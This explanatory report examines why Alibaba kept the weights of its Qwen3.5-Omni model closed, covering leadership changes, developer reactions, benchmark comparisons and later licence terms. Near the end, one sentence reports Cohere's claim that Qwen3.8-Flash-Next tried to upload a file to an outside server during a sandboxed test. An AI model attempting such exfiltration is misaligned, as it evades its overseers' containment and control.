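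|---|---|---|
| Lin Junyang | Technical lead of Qwen | Left Alibaba |
| Yu Bowen | Head of post-training at Qwen | Left Alibaba |
| Zhou Hao | Newly hired from Google DeepMind | Head of post-training at Qwen |
| Zhou Jingren | Head of Tongyi Lab; technology chief of Alibaba Cloud | Head of the Tongyi business unit; chief AI architect |
| Eddie Wu | Chief executive of Alibaba | Chief executive; also head of Alibaba Token Hub |

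Nobody seems to have taken over all of Lin's job. Zhou Jingren was promoted nine days after the release of Qwen3.5-Omni, so his promotion can't have led to the decision, but he already had authority over the Qwen team.

### Why did Lin leave?

Most early reports say Lin left over a reorganisation. Under Lin, the Qwen team had its own groups for every stage of training and worked on text, images, speech and code. Tongyi Lab planned to split it into separate teams for areas such as pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal models, and to merge some of them with other teams in the lab, which would have left Lin managing less. He had also argued for a year that these groups needed to work more closely together. One of Cheng's sources said Lin resigned after turning down the changed role, but a Qwen contributor wrote to him on X, "I know leaving wasn't your choice".

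Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, emphasises rivalry within Alibaba, which sometimes sets several teams to work on the same problem. An insider told Lu that Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a scientist who moved to Tongyi Lab in September 2025 to work on multimodal models. By this account, Lin was winning, but Zhou Hao's arrival gave him another rival at the same level.

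None of these accounts is about whether to publish weights. If they are complete, Lin might have left even if Alibaba had planned to publish the weights of every model it made.

The Financial Times thought openness played a larger part. It reported that senior managers had put Lin under pressure over the resources used to train open models. The pressure grew around the Lunar New Year, when three smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, released models that beat Qwen at coding. "Junyang's team was too focused on benchmark rankings and open source," said the person familiar with Alibaba's strategy who saw no value in open source for the cloud business.

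The newspaper did not name any of its sources for the dispute. It cited two people and a staff memo for its report that disagreements over strategy led to the departures, and several people for the worry that Qwen had no clear way to make money. The sharpest criticism of Lin's team came from only one person, who also praised Zhou Jingren as "capable and in control" and may have been taking the new management's side. Alibaba declined to comment.

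Someone close to Alibaba Cloud gave Lu nearly the opposite view. Like Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, this person thought open models helped the company sell computing power, in this case by building its global influence. So people inside the company probably disagreed about what open models were worth, but the person quoted in the Financial Times may not have spoken for all of its leaders.

### The case for a link

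LatePost provides some of the best evidence that management's doubts about open models affected Omni. It reported on 4 March that people at Alibaba were questioning whether free weights reduced the company's income from API sales. Omni had not yet been released, so nobody could have made up these doubts afterwards to explain why Alibaba withheld the weights.

The doubts had some basis. According to Lu, Qwen had far more downloads than its Chinese rivals, but in the week of 16 February it was missing from the top five on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. LatePost reported that some executives were also disappointed with Qwen3.5 and called it a "half-finished product". Recode China AI suggests that management had once been satisfied with downloads and derivative models but now wanted Qwen to bring in business.

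Wu's forecast that selling models by the token would drive the cloud business supports the same conclusion. The person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the Financial Times that Zhou Jingren would align model development with the company's cloud and revenue goals.

Alibaba released another closed model, Wan2.7-Image, the same week. The Wan models come from a different Tongyi Lab team, one that Lin did not run. Lin's team had once proposed merging with it, but the two teams stayed separate. Lin's absence therefore doesn't explain why Alibaba closed Wan2.7-Image. The two teams may have made separate decisions, but it seems more likely that someone with authority over both, such as Zhou Jingren or Wu, decided to charge for more models. In that case, senior management's priorities mattered more than Lin's departure.

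### Closed models under Lin

Qwen released closed models throughout Lin's time in charge, which is the main reason to doubt that the change of leadership led to the decision. Qwen3-Max is the best-known example, but closed Omni models such as Qwen3-Omni-Flash are more relevant. Either Lin agreed to withhold their weights or he couldn't prevent it.

This argument has limits, because Alibaba also published other Omni models under Lin. If Lin had stayed, he might have persuaded Alibaba to publish Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash or the Light version and sell only Plus. That would have followed the earlier pattern, but there is no evidence that he proposed it.

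Zhou Jingren also had a record of supporting open models, so the change of leadership did not simply replace a supporter with an opponent. He announced the first open Qwen models in August 2023. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, which introduces an interview he gave when Qwen3 came out, describes open source as "non-negotiable" in his strategy. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), insiders said that Zhou Jingren had set Qwen's open-source strategy, rather than Lin alone. The Caixin claim comes from an AI-generated summary that gets some dates wrong, so it needs some caution, but it fits his public actions and statements.

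If Zhou Jingren was largely responsible for the open releases, Lin's departure did not remove the main person behind them, though Zhou could have changed his mind or followed new instructions from Wu.

The short gap between Lin's departure and the release of Qwen3.5-Omni doesn't show whether the change of leadership led to the decision. The Qwen team can't have built a model trained on 100 million hours of recordings in 27 days, so it must have done most of the work while Lin was there. New managers therefore didn't design Omni as a closed product from the start. But withholding a finished model takes no engineering, so if the team had planned to upload the weights on 30 March, somebody could have cancelled the upload that morning.

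The new structure also did not commit Alibaba to closed models. The person familiar with its strategy told the Financial Times that the company would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas. In August, The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* reported that Alibaba had moved back towards open weights since Lin left.

The most likely explanation is that Lin's departure and the decision to keep Omni closed had a common cause. Alibaba's leaders wanted more money from their models. They pressed Lin about the cost of open ones, planned to break up his team and looked for models they could charge for. Omni was nearly ready, and Alibaba hadn't promised to release its weights. If this explanation is right, Lin's resignation removed someone who might have objected, but Alibaba might well have made the same decision if he had stayed.

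### Who decided, and when?

None of these reports names the person who decided to withhold Omni's weights. Zhou Jingren ran the lab and Wu ran the business group above it, so either could have made or approved the decision. The Omni researchers may also have recommended it. According to unverified accounts of the 4 March meeting, Zhou Jingren said that he, too, had sometimes been sidelined. If that is accurate, he may have had less control than his title suggests.

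The date of the decision is just as uncertain. Alibaba could have made it in 2025, when it kept Qwen3-Omni-Flash closed, during the argument over Qwen3.5 in February, or after it set up the Token Hub. An early date would rule out Lin's departure as the cause. A release plan from February that included Omni's weights would be strong evidence that the departure was the cause, but no such plan is known.

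The Financial Times article doesn't settle the question, because it never mentions Qwen3.5-Omni. It refers to closed models that Alibaba released "this month" (April), but Omni came out on 30 March. The newspaper's account of Alibaba's priorities probably applies to Omni too, but its sources did not say so.

Lin could presumably answer some of these questions, but he does not seem to have discussed the Omni decision in public. The afternoon after he resigned, he told his former colleagues on social media to keep working as planned. He later published an essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, about the move from models that reason before answering to models that think in order to act. In August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that plans to build agents for digital and physical tasks. Its investors include Tencent and a fund financed by the Shanghai government.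 The company had not yet released a model, so it was unclear whether Lin would publish the weights of its models. Lin did not respond to a request for comment.

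## What did developers lose, and how did they react?

When Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, developers missed out on a better model than Qwen3-Omni that they could have run and altered themselves. They could still download and use Qwen3-Omni. The loss mattered a lot for some kinds of work and very little for others. Few people seem to have complained about Qwen3.5-Omni itself, and most of the anger was about Alibaba's wider turn towards closed models.

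### What people did with the open weights

Suppose a hospital wants written summaries of recorded consultations. To use Qwen3.5-Omni, it has to send the recordings to Alibaba Cloud, which the patients or the law may not allow. It can keep them on its own servers if it uses the older Qwen3-Omni, but that model handles only about 30 minutes of audio at a time, so staff have to split longer recordings that Qwen3.5-Omni could take whole.

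Researchers lose access to the model's internals. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), for example, studies how information from sound and images flows through multimodal models, work that normally requires the weights.

Developers can still test a closed model from the outside. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) measured how well models keep up a spoken conversation in ten languages, then replaced audio with transcripts to check whether the models were mishearing. With Qwen3.5-Omni, transcripts of the earlier turns raised the average score by 1.6 points, but transcripts of the whole conversation made no difference, so mishearing was probably not its main weakness. Finding out what was would require looking inside the model, which only Alibaba can do.

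Anyone who wants to repeat the test also needs Alibaba to keep the same version running, which isn't a concern with a downloaded copy of Qwen3-Omni.

Some developers used the weights to build other models. The chip company NVIDIA used Qwen3-Omni to describe large numbers of sounds and video clips, as it explains in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026). It then used an open model from OpenAI to turn the descriptions into questions and answers, and trained a competing open omnimodal model on them. Alibaba also used the Captioner, one of the three open versions of Qwen3-Omni, while training the Talker of its closed new model, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*.

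Nobody outside Alibaba can retrain Qwen3.5-Omni to change how it speaks, as other developers have tried to do with Qwen3-Omni. To train Qwen3-Omni's Talker on new recordings, developers first have to convert the recordings into the kind of speech tokens that the Talker learned to produce. Somebody started a discussion about this on the model's GitHub page in 2025. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) offered a method based on Mimi, an existing program that turns speech into tokens. The paper also cites code that other developers have published for fine-tuning the Talker.

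Qwen3-Omni was hard to run well even with the weights. In December 2025, a commenter on Hacker News explained that none of the usual open-source programs for running models at speed supported all of it. One library could run the whole model, but extremely slowly. Another commenter's team had got spoken conversation working by adding support for the Talker themselves. The software has improved since then, and vLLM-Omni, a system designed to run models of this kind, came out in early 2026. But for several months, many people who downloaded Qwen3-Omni probably couldn't hold a fluent conversation with it.

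### Alibaba's test on Sichuan speech

One of Alibaba's own experiments illustrates what fine-tuning can do. On 18 September 2026, the company launched a newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The same day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) that this model had taken 12 hours to train an older one to understand Sichuan dialect much better.

According to the technical report *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the Qwen team gave the new model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, a copy of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, and asked for a usable improved version within the time limit. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash chose a set of Sichuan recordings for the test, fixed the scoring rules and measured how well the small model did before any training. It then listened to samples, identified the small model's typical mistakes and prepared 3,413 training examples aimed at them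 over four rounds. It kept the changes that worked and undid the rest.

The small model's character error rate fell from 25.79% before the training to 15.30% after it, a relative reduction of about 41%. This rate works like the word error rate but counts characters.

The result may slightly overstate the improvement, because Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash used test scores to decide which changes to keep, and Alibaba reports the final score on the same recordings. Some changes may have helped only with those recordings. However, four rounds give little opportunity for lucky gains, and a fall of more than ten points is large. Alibaba doesn't report whether the small model got worse at standard Mandarin. The tuned model still gets about one character in six or seven wrong, so someone would need to check its transcripts.

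A company in Sichuan may not need to fine-tune a model, because Qwen3.5-Omni already recognises Sichuanese and the API may be easier to use. Fine-tuning is more useful for a dialect that Alibaba doesn't list, or for a trade with its own vocabulary, such as the names of ship parts. Customers can put a list of terms in the prompt for Qwen3.5-Omni, but they can't retrain the model unless Alibaba offers that as a service.

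The experiment also suggests which weights these developers would have found most useful. Alibaba wanted to show how to adapt a small model for work where cost matters, and it went back to Qwen2.5-Omni for one. The open versions of Qwen3-Omni all have 30 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-Omni has no open version. Publishing Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus would not have helped these developers much, because a model that may take up 800 gigabytes is too expensive for a small company to retrain. The Flash or Light version could have been a much better starting point.

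Independent researchers have had some success with the same older generation. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Omni to answer spoken questions in many languages. The training used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Judges preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's 60.6% of the time on average. In tests of other skills, the word error rate in transcription barely changed, from 49.7% to 50.4%, and translation got slightly worse.

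Another paper, *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026), raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by at least 3 points on each of four tests of video with sound. When the improved model reasoned before answering, it matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of the tests, WorldSense. Outside developers can therefore still substantially improve an open model that is more than a year old. The researchers might have got further with Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, which already does better on these tests, if its weights had been available.

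### Which open models could replace it?

The most obvious alternative was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which came out in April 2026, within about a month of Qwen3.5-Omni. It is the same size as Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters and about 3 billion active for each token. NVIDIA published the weights along with part of the training data and code.

The table compares it with the three Qwen models on the same tests, using scores from NVIDIA and Alibaba. Where a company tested an open model both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the better result.

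| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (open) | Qwen3-Omni (open) | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash (closed) | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench (spoken dialogue) | 89.4 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| MMAU (speech, music and other sounds) | 74.6 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| DailyOmni (video with sound) | 74.5 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| WorldSense (video with sound) | 55.4 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 62.8 |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings (word error rate, lower is better) | 2.96% | 3.22% | 2.4% | 2.23% |

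In spoken dialogue, both open models beat Flash, although they had the advantage of reasoning before they answered. All four models transcribe English well. The closed models have their largest lead on DailyOmni, where Plus is about ten points ahead of Nemotron. A developer analysing videos would notice the difference more than one transcribing English calls.

Nemotron is also easier to run. NVIDIA offers a compressed version of 20.9 gigabytes, about a third of the full size, and found it lost less than 1% of its accuracy in the typical test. On one of its chips, the company measured more than 500 tokens per second from Nemotron and 175 to 210 from Qwen3-Omni. But it ran Nemotron mostly with four-bit weights and Qwen3-Omni with eight-bit ones, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

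Nemotron's main drawback is that it doesn't produce speech. According to NVIDIA, it takes in sound and outputs text, so a helpline would need a separate program, such as the open Qwen3-TTS, to read the replies aloud. Unlike a Talker, that program would receive only the words. Another drawback is that NVIDIA's speech recognition tests were in English. Qwen3-Omni was still a strong choice for an open model that takes in and produces speech in several languages.

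The open Qwen3-Omni may also have been closer to its closed successor than Alibaba's own scores suggest. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) tests how well omnimodal models work as assistants, for instance by following a process or responding without being asked. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 51.6 overall and Qwen3-Omni 51.2, both well behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 66.4. Plus was much better than Qwen3-Omni at responding unprompted, with 61.0 against 50.0, but slightly worse on a group of real-world cases.

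This is only one benchmark, and other differences in the table are larger, but it suggests that some developers could stay with Qwen3-Omni without giving up much. The other open models in the comparison were further behind. Baichuan-Omni-1.5, from another Chinese company, scored 43.2, the same as Qwen2.5-Omni, and VITA-1.5 scored 24.6.

### Reactions to Qwen3.5-Omni

When the Qwen team released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025, Willison called it "today's most exciting announcement" on a day when the team had made several. Qwen3.5-Omni seems to have had a quieter reception. Its Product Hunt listing, dated 31 March 2026, got 141 upvotes and two comments. The person who posted it praised the model and told readers how to try the demos. The Decoder noted the missing weights but did not criticise Alibaba for withholding them.

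The angriest response to the model itself was Virtual Uncle's early April blog post, *Alibaba Just Killed the Thing That Made Qwen Matter*. It praises Qwen3.5-Omni but accuses Alibaba of abandoning the developers who had made Qwen popular. It also wrongly claims that every earlier Qwen model was open, overlooking the closed Max and Omni models.

The reaction may have been muted partly because some people expected the weights to follow, and partly because the launch competed for attention with Qwen3.6-Plus, which came out the same week and which many more developers had a use for. In a long online discussion of Qwen3.6-Plus, one programmer said that the Omni models had always been closed, and nobody corrected this. That fits Alibaba Cloud's statement that developers were less interested in the Omni line. But a muted reaction online is weak evidence of low interest, since a company that depends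 on a model may not post about it.

### Reactions to the wider shift

The argument over Qwen3.6-Plus was livelier and mostly concerned Alibaba's strategy. One American commenter had supported Chinese AI companies because they gave their models away, and saw no reason to pay for a closed Chinese model that was worse than the American ones. A Canadian disagreed and wanted a serious competitor to American companies, even a closed one. Someone else suggested that Alibaba set a revenue target for each model and publish the weights once the model reached it.

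Others thought the complaints were overdone. They pointed out that Alibaba had always sold its best text models as a service, that it had promised smaller open versions of Qwen3.6, and that everyone still had the older models. Some had long assumed that the free models were advertising, and they were surprised that anyone had thought otherwise.

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) took a harsher view on 9 April, describing Alibaba as pulling up the ladder. The article counts Qwen3.5-Omni among three closed releases in three days but gives more space to Alibaba's Wan video models. Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 but withheld those of Wan 2.5. More than 100 developers upvoted a GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights, which had still not appeared.

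The mood improved a week later, when Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April. Many people could run this text and vision model at home. The Hacker News thread *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* reached 407 points within about two hours. "We were worried Qwen was going to suffer," wrote one commenter, referring to the people who had left the team. The new model didn't help developers who needed speech, but it reassured those who cared mainly about text and code.

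DeepLearning.AI was more disappointed. In 2025, its newsletter, The Batch, welcomed the first open Omni model in *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights* and called Alibaba's open models "a gift". In 2026, after Alibaba released another closed text model, the newsletter's editors wrote in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* that they were "saddened by Alibaba's turn toward closed weights" but pleased that the less capable models were still open. They also argued that AI companies need to find new ways to earn money from open weights, so they did not treat Alibaba's need for revenue as unreasonable. Their examples of closed models included Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, but not Qwen3.5-Omni.

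### Did developers lose "the foundation"?

Virtual Uncle made the strongest claim about the damage, writing that developers "lost the foundation their stack was built on", where a stack is the set of software that a product relies on. The post applied this claim to 290,000 developers and 113,000 models derived from Qwen.

Those numbers cover the whole Qwen family, and most of its downloads are of text models. A developer who had built a chatbot on Qwen3 lost nothing when Alibaba kept an audio model closed, and could download Qwen3.6-35B-A3B seventeen days later.

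The claim that developers lost something is more reasonable for people who had built on Qwen3-Omni, but it is still inaccurate. Their copies worked the same on 31 March as on 29 March, and Alibaba could not revoke the Apache 2.0 licence, but these developers could no longer count on the next upgrade. Wan's users were already in this position. Jordamøn notes that the versions people share on Civitai, a site for AI-generated images and video, are modified copies of the older open weights.

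An ageing model becomes a problem when competitors have a better one. For example, a start-up's voice assistant built on Qwen3-Omni can accept speech in 19 languages, while a rival that pays for Qwen3.5-Omni can offer 74. The start-up could move to the API, but it would have to pay Alibaba for every minute and give up its fine-tuned model. It could switch to Nemotron and find another way to produce speech, or stay with Qwen3-Omni and try to add the languages its customers need, as the researchers did with Qwen2.5-Omni.

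Switching would waste some of its earlier work, because fine-tuned weights only work with the model they were trained for. The recordings and corrected transcripts it had collected would still be useful. A set like the 3,413 examples from the Sichuan experiment could help train almost any open model that accepts audio, so a developer who keeps such data can change models with much less work than one who has to start again.

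## Did Alibaba keep its later models closed?

Between the end of March and early December 2026, Alibaba published the weights of at least six more Qwen models and withheld those of about as many. The open ones included Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model at the time. But it does not seem to have published another Omni model.

### The releases

The table lists the main releases after Qwen3.5-Omni. The dates of the open models up to mid-August come from Qwen's release log on GitHub.

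| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 April | Wan2.7-Image | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
| About 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | Free download |
| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Open | Free download |
| Between late April and July | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
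| 3 August (weights 12 August) | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, without some features | Custom licence; large hosts need permission |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | Custom licence; all commercial hosts need permission |
| 18 September | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Apparently closed | Alibaba's services only |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
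| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open | Apache 2.0 |

In April, Alibaba went back to giving away its smaller text models and selling the largest. The earlier Max models were also closed, so Digital Applied, a digital agency, was wrong to describe Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as the first flagship that Alibaba had shipped with closed weights.

Qwen's log has no entries between 22 April and 12 August, and it lists no open model from the Qwen3.7 generation. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max together with a multimodal model, Qwen3.7-Plus-Preview. In July, a developer could reasonably have concluded that Alibaba was giving up on open weights.

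### What Alibaba published of Qwen3.8-Max

On 3 August, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max through its API and said it would publish the weights the following week, as Zhang reported in the Global Times. ModelScope announced the release of the weights late on 12 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), and the files are also on Hugging Face as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It was the first Max model that people outside Alibaba could download.

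The downloadable version lacks some features of the hosted version that Alibaba sells. Qwen explains on the model page that the downloadable version reads only text and has to reason before every answer. The hosted version also accepts images and video, can answer without reasoning first, and has built-in tools and a context window of a million tokens.

Some of these differences matter little, such as the open version's window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million, as they could with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The lack of vision is more serious. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained the model on text and images together from the start, so the published version lacks an ability the original had. With Qwen3.5, Alibaba had sold extras around a model that people could download whole, but this time it held back part of the model itself.

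Developers who needed vision could use Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published two days later, in August, with all its features. The model could run on a consumer computer and scored 52 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. That was five points above Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship that Alibaba had refused to publish in the spring.

Few people could run the open Qwen3.8-Max themselves. At four bits per weight, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 1,200 gigabytes. That fits on a single server with the newest NVIDIA or AMD chips, while the eight-bit version needs at least two, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article by Tencent's technology news service republished by 华尔街见闻. Most developers would therefore use the model through a company that hosts it, and Alibaba wrote the model's licence with those companies in mind.

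### Earning money from open weights

Five days before the weights came out, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to charge large commercial users a share of their revenue from the model. Alibaba was still negotiating and had not settled on a percentage. Reuters had reported the plan and compared it with the terms the Chinese start-up Moonshot set for its open model, Kimi K3, which apply to companies with more than $20 million in annual sales.

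A revenue share would let Alibaba earn money when other companies run its open models on their servers. Most of that use had earned it nothing until then.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max lets anyone use, change, host and sell the model, but it covers hosts and makers of AI work assistants only up to $50 million in yearly revenue. It also requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

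The $50 million threshold applies to the revenue of a company's whole corporate group, not just what it earns from Qwen. A large cloud company would therefore need permission before selling any access to the model, but a small host would not.

Suppose a large host earns $10 million a year from Qwen3.8-Max and agrees to pay Alibaba 10%. (The percentage is invented, since no agreed figure is public.) Alibaba would get $1 million a year without supplying any chips or electricity, whereas under Apache 2.0 it would get nothing. If Alibaba's own hosting made a 5% profit, in line with the single-digit margin of its cloud business, it would have to sell $20 million worth of tokens to earn as much.

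The fee would also protect Alibaba's API from being undercut. Alibaba charged overseas customers $6 per million output tokens. A host that matched this price would pay Alibaba 60 cents and keep $5.40, so it would need lower running costs than Alibaba to make the same profit.

This only works if hosts comply. Alibaba can't switch off a downloaded copy, so it would have to find and sue hosts that don't pay. Large companies are easier to find than small ones and have more to lose from a lawsuit, which may be one reason for the revenue threshold.

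Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has a custom licence, according to the article from Tencent's news service, with a rule about displaying the model's name and a separate agreement for large businesses that sell access to it. The two licences cover different types of business. If Reuters' figure is right, Alibaba's terms are more generous to medium-sized hosts, because they apply from $50 million a year, while Moonshot's apply from $20 million.

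### A stricter licence for a smaller model

Two weeks later, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on tighter terms. The model has 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active for each token, and gave developers an early look at Qwen4's design, according to Constantin (2026) in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

Its licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, has no $50 million threshold. Any company, however small, that sells access to models or an AI work assistant needs permission before using the model commercially. A start-up with revenue of $1 million could therefore host the 2.4-trillion-parameter model for free but would need permission to host this one, which is a nineteenth of the size.

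This makes commercial sense, though it looks backwards. Hardly any small company can afford to run Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba loses little by exempting them. Flash-Next is much cheaper to run, so many small hosts could have competed with Alibaba to sell access to it.

The definitions in the licence closely match Alibaba's own businesses. The licence defines an "AI Work Assistant" as a separate product mainly for coding or office work, and its two examples, Qoder and QwenWork, are both made by Alibaba. The definition leaves out single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for other fields such as shopping, and AI features inside larger products. Services that only pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere don't count as hosts. Companies can use the model internally without permission, as long as they don't give outsiders access to it or its outputs.

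Some developers were unhappy with the licence. One discussion on the model's Hugging Face page is titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" Constantin argues that the licence matters more than the design under the EU's AI Act. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for models under free and open-source licences, and a model that hosts need permission to sell might not qualify.

### Qwen4

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives its prices as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model that people could download, although The Next Web's summary of the article contrasts Qwen4-Max's closed weights with those of "earlier Qwen flagships".

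Alibaba did not explain the change. The launch post promises only smaller open models from the same generation and does not mention publishing Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. Bloomberg reported the same plan in an article that Deccan Chronicle carried as *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

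Alibaba released the first of these smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, after 18 days. It has 35 billion parameters, reads text, images and video, and can process more than a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Alibaba published it under Apache 2.0, so even a large hosting company can sell access to it without paying Alibaba.

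Alibaba may have withheld Qwen4-Max partly to keep its new design secret, but that can't be the main reason, because competitors could learn most of the design from files Alibaba published. It had already published an early version in Flash-Next, and it published the finished design in Qwen4-35B-A3B. The new design changes how the model selects earlier text to attend to, how information passes between its layers, and how it represents short sequences of tokens. Qwen3.8-Max, by contrast, was mostly an enlarged Qwen3.5, which developers had been able to study since February.

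Safety is another possible reason for keeping the weights closed. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and added training to make it less likely to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These measures would be useful whether or not the weights were public, and Stan doesn't report that Alibaba gave safety as a reason for withholding them.

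Alibaba charged 25% less for Qwen4-Max than for Qwen3.8-Max, for both input and output, so if it closed the model to make more money, it didn't do so by raising the price. It may have passed on a saving, since Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion active parameters per token, 25% fewer than Qwen3.8-Max's 95 billion. Alibaba also faced competition from other companies' models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, which scored 67.2 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Qwen4-Max scored 48.5.

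### The next Omni model

Alibaba treated its Omni models differently from its text models. On 18 September, it launched Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash through its own platform. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) reports that the model scored over 26% higher on average than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on 30 of Alibaba's evaluations.

TechNode mentions API access and two sets of tools, Qwen-MM-Plugins and Qwen-Live Harness, but no downloadable weights. The tools help developers use the model for long tasks and live conversations. A harness is the software around a model that sends it files, runs its tools and keeps track of a task. Publishing such software doesn't let anyone run the model without Alibaba, but it makes the API easier to build on, so it may well increase the number of tokens Alibaba sells.

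Alibaba also cut the API's input price to as low as 0.8 yuan per million tokens, according to TechNode. This helps companies that want summaries of their recorded meetings, but not hospitals that can't send recordings of patients to Alibaba Cloud.

By September, Alibaba also had a way to publish an Omni model and still charge competing hosts. Under terms like those of Flash-Next, another cloud provider would have needed permission to sell access. A company that ran the model on its own helpline would probably have paid nothing, because a helpline is not a coding or office product and callers don't get general access to the model. Alibaba would have lost revenue from large helplines but kept some control over competing hosts. It had used this kind of licence for a text model three weeks earlier.

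The timing of Alibaba's text releases also makes it harder to explain the missing Omni weights as a delay. Alibaba published the weights of a small Qwen3.6 model two weeks after Qwen3.6-Plus, and those of a small Qwen4 model less than three weeks after Qwen4-Max. By early December, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had been on sale for eleven weeks and Qwen3.5-Omni for more than eight months, both still without published weights.

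### Downloads in August

Even with some models closed, Qwen was still the world's most downloaded family of open models in August, according to Hugging Face's figures. eWeek reported that Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads of over 460 models.

If that is the total TNW found to be about a third too high, Hugging Face had recorded about 2.25 billion downloads. Alibaba also counts downloads from ModelScope, so about 750 million Qwen downloads there would explain the gap. That is plausible because ModelScope is the largest site of its kind in China.

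Alibaba's count of derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's, is harder to explain this way. ModelScope would need to host nearly as many derivatives as Hugging Face, with no overlap between the sites, but developers often upload the same model to both. Alibaba may use a looser definition of a derivative, but no one can check unless it publishes its method.

Qwen leads on either count, but most of the downloads are of small text models, which Alibaba kept publishing, so the total is weak evidence about Omni.

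### Small models open, large models closed?

Among its text models, Alibaba generally publishes the small ones and sells the large ones. The 27-billion and 35-billion-parameter models were all open, and three of the four Max models were closed.

Qwen3.8-Max is the obvious exception, and it makes Alibaba's decisions harder to explain. Alibaba published its weights in August but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters, and Qwen4-Max has another 328 billion for its new way of representing short sequences. That makes it about 14% larger, which would hardly matter to a company that could already run Qwen3.8-Max.

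The rule may still describe Alibaba's normal practice, with Qwen3.8-Max as an exception. Even then, it doesn't explain the Omni line. Alibaba has published small text models in nearly every generation since 2023, but it offered no small open model for Qwen3.5-Omni or Qwen3.8-Omni.

### A response to rivals?

Competition from Moonshot best explains the exception. Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. It was the largest and best open model yet. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days, and published the weights under a similar licence about two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's.

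In the weeks after Kimi K3 came out, Alibaba could have decided to publish a model it had planned to sell, though it didn't have time to train one of this size. Kimi K3 also gave Alibaba less reason to keep the weights closed. Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, so a company that wanted to run a top Chinese model on its own servers could already do so without Alibaba.

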